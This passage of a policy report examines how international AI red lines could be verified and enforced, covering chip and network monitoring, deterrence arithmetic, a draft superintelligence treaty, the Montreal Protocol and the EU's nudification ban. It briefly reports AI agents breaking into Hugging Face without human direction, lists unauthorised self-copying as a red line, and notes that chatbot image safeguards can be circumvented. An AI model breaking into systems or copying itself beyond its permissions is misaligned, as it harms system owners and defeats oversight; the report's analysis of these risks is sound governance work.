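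Confidential computing is already available on some leading chips, so Harack and colleagues think it might be introduced quickly. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that skilled attackers could break the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. A government would be a far more dangerous attacker because it could take apart the chips in its own data centres. Replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust security features designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust features designed by a Chinese one.

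Network devices look more promising for rivals. They can be much simpler than AI chips, so both countries could inspect the design, make the devices in older factories and attach them to existing machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all of a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to work out from the recordings whether the cluster ran the declared computation and whether that computation complied.

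Another design puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could keep records or refuse to let the chip run without a valid licence. Licensing would make cheating much harder, but would also let whoever issues the licences switch off another country's AI. Proposals to prevent abuse would require several parties to approve a shutdown.

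### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices on the network, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

A whistleblower can reveal a secret data centre that has no monitoring devices. Whistleblowers may face extreme risks, so a treaty would have to provide a reporting channel that the state can't intercept, and probably asylum for the whistleblower's family as well. Inspectors could also interview engineers in a neutral country and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

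How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. These numbers are invented, and people who live under the same secret police don't decide independently. But the example suggests that AI could weaken this method too, if it lets a much smaller team carry out the same project.

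Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into networks without the other country's consent. But their findings can be hard to use in public, because an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe the agency without seeing the evidence.

Some of the verification layers fail together at hidden sites, because network devices and power sensors work only where inspectors have installed them. If a country has smuggled its chips to an unknown building, other countries can detect this only through chip tracking, informants and intelligence.

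### When an inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement's monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage. Better inspections therefore don't always make an agreement easier to reach. If the least monitoring that one side needs is more than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

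Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. The first state complies if its expected loss from breaking the deal is at least as large as the temptation to cheat:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

On the left, *S* is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if caught. The chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period is λ, and τ is the chance that monitors detect the project if it hasn't yet succeeded. On the right, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. The factor δ reflects how much the state cares about the next period.

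Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and δ is close to 1. If a secret project has a 20 percent chance of success, monitors need to catch at least 38 percent of attempts. If better algorithms raise the chance of success to 30 percent and nothing else changes, monitors need to catch at least 71 percent. Faster AI progress would therefore require closer inspections, the kind states are most likely to refuse.

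Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain refused broad inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept limits on arms without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors partly because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow its government. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and three cases are too few to show how often each explanation applies. But they do show that a country may refuse inspections even when it has no prohibited weapons to hide.

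Outsiders can find a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside what it is being used for. An inspector who went in might see model weights, military projects or customers' private data. If confidential computing worked perfectly, the inspector would learn only whether the computation complied, and most of the conflict between transparency and security would disappear.

That would solve the problem for declared data centres, but not for hidden ones. To show that it has no secret chips, a country may have to let inspectors into any suspicious building at short notice, including a military base. Encrypting an AI model would not protect other secrets there, which could include missiles or the layout of a command post. Inspectors would also learn where the declared chips are, which could help an enemy bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military AI chips in containers that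 inspectors seal and monitor before the owner moves them to a secret place. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Unlike an ordinary inspection, confidential computing can also fail because of a hardware flaw, which might let the inspecting country steal the other's best model or let the inspected country forge its test results. Governments would have to trust the technology with their most valuable secrets before they had much experience with it.

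### Which red lines can outsiders check?

Limits on training are the easiest red lines to verify because large training runs need so much equipment. The table shows how verification differs for other red lines.

| Red line | What it leaves to find | Most useful checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute cap | Chips, power use, heat, purchases | Chip tracking, inspections, compute accounting | Small or scattered hidden sites |
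| Releasing a model that fails a safety test | The model and its test results | Tests in a neutral data centre | Poor tests, or a different model in use |
| Automating AI research beyond a limit | Code, prompts, new training methods | Review of training runs, screening of AI use | Research on unmonitored chips |
| Unauthorised self-copying | Network traffic, server records | Network devices, server logs | Machines outside the scheme |
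| Mass surveillance | Cameras, but not the software behind them | Whistleblowers, intelligence | Disputes about the purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon, but not its latest software | Intelligence, limited inspections | Military secrecy |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing visible from outside | Intelligence, defectors | A rubber stamp looks like a decision |

For a red line on capabilities, inspectors must make sure that they are testing the model the country actually uses. A country could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. Comparing fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use would expose the switch, provided that the inspectors know about every data centre where the country runs its models. Even if the fingerprints match, the test could fail to detect a prohibited capability.

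A limit on AI research is more intrusive to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to screen everything people ask AI systems on monitored chips, and the answers they get, for signs of prohibited research. This would put a great many people's private conversations under surveillance to find a few researchers. A narrower option is to review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might develop a method on a small hidden cluster, but it would be tempted to use a large, monitored one when it needed more computing power.

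Rules on AI-enabled weapons are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and expect it to be no better than "limited" after five years of serious work. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs a person's approval to fire, but its owner could install software that removes this requirement later the same day.

Human control of nuclear launch leaves the fewest traces. Two command posts could have identical equipment and both require two officers to turn their keys before a missile can leave. At one, the officers might question the computer's warning and call other radar stations. At the other, they might have trained to turn the keys within thirty seconds whenever the computer recommends it. The records of who turned which key could look the same at both. An inspector would need to watch exercises and read the launch procedures to tell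 the posts apart, and no nuclear power would show these to a rival.

An inspector could check something simpler, such as whether any cable connects an AI system to the launch equipment. But proving that no other route to a launch exists is far harder than showing that a person holds a key. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are only about intentions or beliefs, because these can't be verified even in theory. A promise that an officer will "truly decide" comes close to this. Governments may still keep such a promise, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war, but their rivals would mostly have to trust that they do.

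### What is ready in 2026?

The methods that work today are mostly the ones that need the least technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and don't allow continuous monitoring of a site. The table compares the main methods. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, except where the table names another source.

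| Method | Position in 2026 | Estimated time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Usable if governments consent | Less than a year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable, with uncertain results | Less than a year |
| Satellites and other intelligence | In use, weak for small sites | Less than a year for satellites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Possible with existing equipment | Less than a year |
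| Chips that report their location | Simple in principle, but attackers might steal the keys | 2 to 4 years |
| Redoing parts of logged training | Research methods, vulnerable to false logs | 1 to 5 years |
| Confidential computing | On sale and in pilots, probably not safe against a state | 1 to 4 years to match tested and deployed models |
| Network devices | Proposed designs | Several months at best (Harack and colleagues) |
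| Secure processors in sealed boxes | Proposed designs | 2 to 5 years |

These are estimates of how long the work would take, so the two years since 2024 have brought a method closer only if somebody has been working on it. Scher and Thiergart allow about another year after that work to mass-produce the sealed boxes and fit them to existing chips. The estimate of several months for network devices is optimistic, because the cost and time of deploying them on a large scale are still unclear, according to Harack and colleagues.

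Harack and colleagues find that countries could already verify many AI agreements, but their best examples are agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Most proposals to limit the training of frontier models depend on such rules.

Until the technology is ready, governments can give inspectors more access instead. An inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a secure chip to report on it. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many agreements soon if they had enough political will. But this runs into the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the methods available now are the most intrusive ones. Those that would protect a country's secrets still need years of work, so governments would have to reveal more under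 an agreement signed in 2027 than under one signed in 2032.

Waiting would make checking harder, because better algorithms will make hidden training runs smaller in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that any of these methods would work against a state that had a superintelligent AI system helping it evade them. Governments could prepare now without a treaty, for instance by recording where new chips go. Harack and colleagues also advise them to build AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing anything else.

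## What would happen after a violation, and who would decide?

Detecting a violation achieves little if the violator can afford to ignore the consequences. The simplest theory of deterrence holds that people obey a rule when breaking it would cost them more, on average, than they would gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a company could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a prohibited model before its rivals, and regulators detect one such violation in five. To deter the release, the penalty must be more than $10 billion, five times the gain. If regulators detected half of all violations, a penalty above $4 billion would be enough. Better verification allows smaller penalties, which governments are more likely to impose.

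The formula assumes that a penalty always follows detection. But countries often escape punishment even when they are caught, because they have allies and because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. If governments punish only half of the violations they detect, the chance of a penalty falls from 20 to 10 percent, and the penalty must exceed ten times the gain to deter a violation.

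### When punishment comes too late

A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. A cap on fines, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, weakens deterrence further. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that limited liability is justified only if insurance, regulation or compensation funds cover the harm a company does. None of these could make up for a catastrophe, so the piece calls for licences, independent tests and a legal power to halt dangerous work before it causes harm.

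The threat of punishment also fails to deter a government that expects an AI system to make it so militarily dominant that nobody could punish it afterwards. A penalty would work only if other countries could impose it before the project succeeded. If a training run takes 100 days and the other countries need six months to agree on sanctions, the government would not be deterred even if it knew it would be caught.

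Deterrence does not prevent every violation. Even if penalties cut each of 20 developers' chance of crossing a red line to 1 percent a year, the chance that at least one of them would cross it is about 18 percent a year and 63 percent over five years. That is far too high for irreparable harms such as an engineered pandemic.

The threat of a penalty also cannot deter something that nobody decided to do. No human directed the individual steps when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so nobody weighed the gain against a penalty. A possible fine can still persuade a company to secure its test networks, but only if the company takes the risk seriously beforehand. For dangers like these, the power to stop work in time matters more than the size of the fine.

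People also disagree about how much a violator would gain. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, and racing ahead while the other holds back is worth only 8, because the race might end in disaster. Neither would then gain by cheating, and an agreement would mainly have to reassure each side that the other was complying.

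But if a country values winning the race at 15, cheating is worth 5 more than restraint. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 25 to deter cheating, which is more than the value of winning. Leaders who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about how harsh the penalties need to be.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Those checks might be enough between two countries that both prefer restraint, but if either would rather get ahead, they would need to be backed by penalties.

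### Do treaties with penalties work better?

The broadest evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman explained on the Democracy Without Borders website. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

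A review by Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by team members Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, which summarises the review, calls enforcement the main factor that drafters can adjust. Drafters of a weapons treaty, for example, can add a penalty even though the treaty's subject is fixed.

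"Enforcement" can mean something mild in this kind of research. The protocol for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties. The vaccine paper reports that successful treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms as well as long-term legal processes. The review therefore doesn't show that the harshest penalties work best.

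The results are even harder to apply to security treaties. A researcher can compare tariffs in a hundred countries before and after a trade deal, but an arms control treaty may have only two parties, and its purpose may be to prevent a war that was unlikely in any given year. Such a treaty could succeed without any effect that a statistical study would detect. Governments also hide violations of security treaties, which makes the data on compliance less reliable.

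The comparison between treaties was not an experiment either, because states choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept. They may accept strong penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, and a trade treaty gives the injured country an obvious way to retaliate. Researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist, although Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. The review is a good reason to doubt that a red line will work merely because states have signed it, but it is much weaker evidence about which penalty to attach.

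### What could follow a violation?

The table compares the main proposals. The speeds are rough judgements of how soon each consequence would reduce the danger.

| Consequence | Who could impose it | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a licence | The developer's own government | Days | The government may protect its leading company |
| Loss of market access | Countries that buy the product | Weeks or months | The developer can still use the system internally |
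| Chip export restrictions | The few countries that make chips or chip-making machines | Months or years | Existing chips keep working |
| Economic sanctions | Large economies or the UN Security Council | Months or years | They hurt both sides, and third countries may help the violator |
| Compulsory shutdown | The developer's government, or whoever controls the chips | Minutes to days | It misses hidden machines and copied models |

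In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, describes the administration's approach as licensing in practice and complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Penalties can stop a particular model, but without a published standard other developers don't know how to comply.

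Other countries can close their markets without the cooperation of the developer's government. Under the Beijing scientists' proposal, if a country's regulations failed an audit, every developer there would be shut out, including those that had followed the rules. This seems unfair, but it would give compliant developers a strong reason to demand better regulation at home. Closing markets would do little to stop a military system that was not meant for sale.

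Chip restrictions could be more powerful because every frontier developer needs chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that specially designed chips would need to operate, or having chips deactivate themselves when a user exceeds a compute cap. Such controls could stop a training run partway through, but most existing chips lack them. An ordinary export ban cuts off only future deliveries, so a developer that already owned the 29,000 chips in the earlier example could finish its run.

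Export bans are also less useful as threats once they are in place. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has fewer new restrictions to threaten, though it could offer to lift the existing ones as a reward. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes threatening to throttle trade to get an agreement in the first place. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the limits would have to be mutual.

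Compulsory shutdown is the only consequence on the list that removes the danger directly, provided nobody has copied the model elsewhere. It is also expensive. The Common Dreams piece cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and can't cancel about 80 percent of it. Spread evenly, the part it can't cancel would be around $114 million a day, which the company would owe even if a regulator had halted its work. The prospect of such losses should deter violations, but it would also give the company and its investors a strong reason to fight a shutdown order.

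### Who would decide?

Someone has to decide whether a violation has occurred and what should follow. Proposals differ mainly in how much power governments would give up.

An international agency would need the most power. OpenAI's Sam Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such an agency for AI in detail. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could approve an inspection, so no country could veto a visit to its own data centres. The agency could also pause a declared training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, without first proving that anyone had broken a rule.

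The *Foreign Affairs* essay *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem with the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI") argues that the nuclear comparison is too optimistic, because nuclear material is easier to track than the components of AI, and because governments built nuclear weapons while private companies build most AI. An agency for AI would therefore need authority over companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and experts on how AI could help people make chemical weapons. Yet, as Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, it can't compel an AI company to hand over its test results.

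Governments could instead use the AI safety institutes that several have already set up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of the institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Using the institutes would be faster than creating a new agency, and they already employ people who can test models.

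However, each institute depends on its own government. According to Hyperdimensional, in 2026 senior officials fired the new head of the US institute within days, and its remaining staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of the crisis over Anthropic's models. A foreign institute could find an American developer in violation, but it would need the US government to enforce its decision.

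Private verification firms licensed by a government would be easier to staff, since they can pay specialists more than most governments do. Developers would need a certificate from one of these firms. If developers chose and paid their own verifiers, the verifiers would compete to be lenient. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a levy on the whole industry. A verifier could refuse to issue a certificate, but the refusal would have no effect unless a regulator or a customer required one.

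An international standards body would leave enforcement entirely to national regulators. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), sees little hope at present that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but considers a standards body modelled on the boards that oversee global finance realistic in the short term. The bodies that set international banking standards can't fine a bank, but national regulators turn their standards into binding rules. This arrangement works best when each country wants its own companies to be safe, and less well when the country benefits from the violation.

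The leaders of Finland and Norway want governments to explore a UN institution that would rely on meetings of states. A meeting can establish the facts and put pressure on a government, but it can't halt a training run. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The institution would be more useful for alerting a smaller group of countries that had already agreed on how to respond.

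Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare broader strategies: stopping the spread of dangerous AI, verifying agreed limits, and giving a single international body a monopoly. They conclude it is too early to tell which is most feasible. A monopoly would make violations simpler to define, because any project outside it would be a violation. But it would also concentrate the technology in one organisation, with no competitor or outside regulator to correct its mistakes.

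### A draft treaty, from complaint to military force

The most detailed published rules on violations are in the draft treaty on superintelligence by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a procedure that becomes more forceful at each step:

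1. A country tells another about its concern. The other has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, an executive council can request more information or approve a challenge inspection. The host must then admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
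4. As a last resort, it can recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. The drafters halved this to five, hoping that countries would wait for a ruling before acting alone. This first step requires little more than a reliable way to pass on a question. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the channel has no verification or enforcement.

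The council in this version starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The version with 15 council members avoids this veto, but a superpower that lost the vote might ignore the result. The two countries are more likely to join under the consensus rule, because neither could be outvoted.

Under one clause, if a technical body can't confirm that a group of chips complies with the rules, the owner must switch them off until it can, even if nobody has proved a violation. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, as the sample clause on biological weapons did. It also discourages delay, since a country that obstructs inspectors loses the use of its chips in the meantime. But the clause can only apply to chips that somebody has found.

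As a last resort, the treaty would let any member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence attack that project, whether or not the host country had signed. Except in an emergency, the attacker would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

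A government that had just lost a data centre to a missile would be under enormous pressure to break that promise. The legal basis is also doubtful. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Many international lawyers would not accept that training an AI model is an armed attack, however dangerous the model.

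False alarms are another serious problem. Suppose 1 in 100 suspicious data centres hides a prohibited project, and the available evidence identifies 90 percent of these but also wrongly incriminates 5 percent of the innocent ones. About 85 percent of the accusations would be false. That may be tolerable if the result is a three-day pause and an inspection, but not if it is an air strike. A treaty could therefore require little evidence for consequences that are easy to reverse and much more for those that are not.

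The draft treaty is also designed to stop a country from avoiding the rules by leaving. A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

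The handover matters more than the notice period, because a country that kept its chips could complete three 100-day training runs during the year's notice. But the country would still hold the chips, and might refuse to surrender them if it had decided to race. The drafters cite North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances.

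The MIRI researchers mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Or countries could keep important data centres in a third country, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Either arrangement would make withdrawal much less attractive, but a government might refuse to join if a rival could shut down its AI during an unrelated crisis.

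### How the Montreal Protocol handled similar problems

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has joined, and *Lessons for COP30* credits the treaty with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Its designers combined penalties for countries that stayed out of the treaty with help for countries that struggled to comply.

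The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop buying the restricted chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them as well. A country that stayed out to profit from CFCs would lose most of its customers. However, a non-member could keep trading if it showed that it was meeting the treaty's limits. Similarly, an AI treaty could allow chip sales to a country outside the treaty if inspectors could verify how it used the chips.

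Poorer countries with low consumption got ten extra years to meet the original limits. In 1990 the members also created a fund to help these countries pay for new equipment and training. The committee that runs it, on which richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats, approved about $4 billion in projects over the fund's first three decades. For AI, the equivalent might be access to existing models, or computing power for hospitals and universities. A country that has no frontier developers gives up little by accepting a limit on training, but it might still want something in return for admitting inspectors.

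The Montreal Protocol also solved much of the problem of keeping thresholds up to date. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without asking every parliament to ratify the change. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the richer and most of the poorer countries. The original treaty would have only halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

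Adding new chemicals still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under similar rules, members of an AI treaty could lower a compute cap within months, but adding a red line for a new danger would take longer.

Some countries missed their deadlines under the Montreal Protocol. Russia reported in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs in time. The other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its CFC factories. Production ended in 2000. Money would have less influence over a government that believed its AI project would decide the balance of power.

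CFCs were also easier to give up than advanced AI is likely to be. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and customers mostly wanted a working refrigerator, whatever gas it contained. Similarly, a developer might replace a model that can design viruses with one that can't and lose few customers. But developers would have no such substitute under a limit on general capability, because customers are paying for that capability.

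The Montreal Protocol's most serious known breach became public in 2018. Scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US atmospheric agency NOAA reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 25 percent since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. An environmental group then found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using it. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China.

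Illegal CFC-11 production in China went undetected for about six years, even though the gas spreads through the atmosphere and any country with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. The Montreal Protocol's members imposed no trade penalty on China, whose government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. China had little reason to protect a few small factories that were breaking its own laws, but a government that had ordered a secret AI project would have strong reason to protect it.

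## What happens when red lines are written into national law?

A treaty on AI red lines would reach most companies through national law. The EU already has a law of this kind, the AI Act, whose Article 5 bans certain AI practices in every member state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law in the world to set such red lines.

The original list has eight entries, which took effect on 2 February 2025:

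- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children
- social scoring
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or school
- inferring traits such as religion from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places

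Few of these prohibitions apply in all circumstances. The ban on manipulation applies only if a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) gives the example of imperceptible sounds or images that influence what people buy. That might be legal if it only led them to buy a slightly more expensive shampoo. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. Schwab and colleagues classify 90 percent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional.

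The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the eight bans in February 2025. According to a Commission review, the rules for enforcing Article 5 applied only from 2 August 2026, so companies spent eighteen months under prohibitions that regulators could not fully enforce.

### One ban, from scandal to enforcement

The EU's newest prohibition shows each step from public demand to enforcement. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gained image-editing tools, and users of the social network X created large numbers of sexualised images of real women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that regulators almost immediately opened investigations under the EU's existing laws on online platforms and data protection. Legislators also wanted to ban the tools themselves. When they agreed on the text of the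 ban in May, negotiator Michael McNamara said the EU had "drawn a red line" (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026).

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, nobody may sell or use AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous consent". A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions for bodies such as the police.

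Each of those conditions limits the ban. It doesn't cover cartoons or invented people. Soares (2026) notes in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that cultures disagree about what counts as intimate. Some Muslim women would consider a fake picture of themselves without a hijab a serious violation, even though it isn't sexually explicit.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) divides the ban into three parts. Companies may not sell a system made for nudification, they may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, and nobody may use a system to make such images. The first and third parts are ordinary limits on use. The second is closer to a behaviour red line because it covers even a general-purpose chatbot whose developer never intended it to undress anyone. Like an if-then commitment,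 it lets a company sell a system with the dangerous ability only if safeguards are in place.

An inspector can test those safeguards by asking a chatbot for prohibited pictures, but the Act doesn't specify how often a system may fail. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* ("How the EU wants to curb sexualised deepfakes") that OpenAI and Google block such requests, but that people can get around the blocks. It is unclear whether producing one prohibited picture in a thousand attempts makes a system illegal. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know exactly what regulators expect.

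The law also covers open-weight models. Köver explains that if someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, the result counts as a new system for which that person is liable. But this rule doesn't help anyone find a modified copy on a private computer.

### The first days of the ban

On paper, the nudification ban comes closer to meeting all five conditions for an enforceable prohibition than any of the eight international texts compared earlier. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can investigate, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

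For small and medium-sized companies, however, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €7 billion, while a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the harm comes from small sites, many based outside the EU. The maximum penalty is therefore lowest for the sites that cause most of the harm, and some of them may never pay it.

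Many of the authorities are not ready either. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising a Politico report, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. Belgium needs a new law to appoint its authorities, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* reports that parliament has not set a date for the vote. Germany's regulator, by contrast, has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI.

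On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible. The Commission began by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It used its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because app stores and search engines are easier for regulators to reach than the sites themselves.

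It is too early to judge a ban that is a few days old. But the first eight bans in Article 5 have applied for 22 months, and regulators don't appear to have announced a fine under any part of the article. Some companies may have withdrawn illegal products without being fined, but nobody has counted such cases.

Shultz and colleagues also criticise EU rules for relying on victims to find and report deepfake pornography, and want regulators to search for violations themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time. For 22 others, a page about them linked to a tool that could make such images. Regulators can find nudification sites by searching the web because the sites have to advertise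 to attract customers, but they could not find a secret training run or surveillance programme that way.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Other jurisdictions have binding prohibitions too, but Article 5 is the largest set that Schwab and colleagues found. They examined rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official sources and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They recorded what each provision required and who it applied to, and noted where a jurisdiction had no rule. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

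The method shows what the texts require but not whether anyone obeys or enforces them. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They also left out rules on defence and national security, which may contain prohibitions that other rules lack.

Even so, national rules differ widely from the red lines debated internationally. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions deal with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates.

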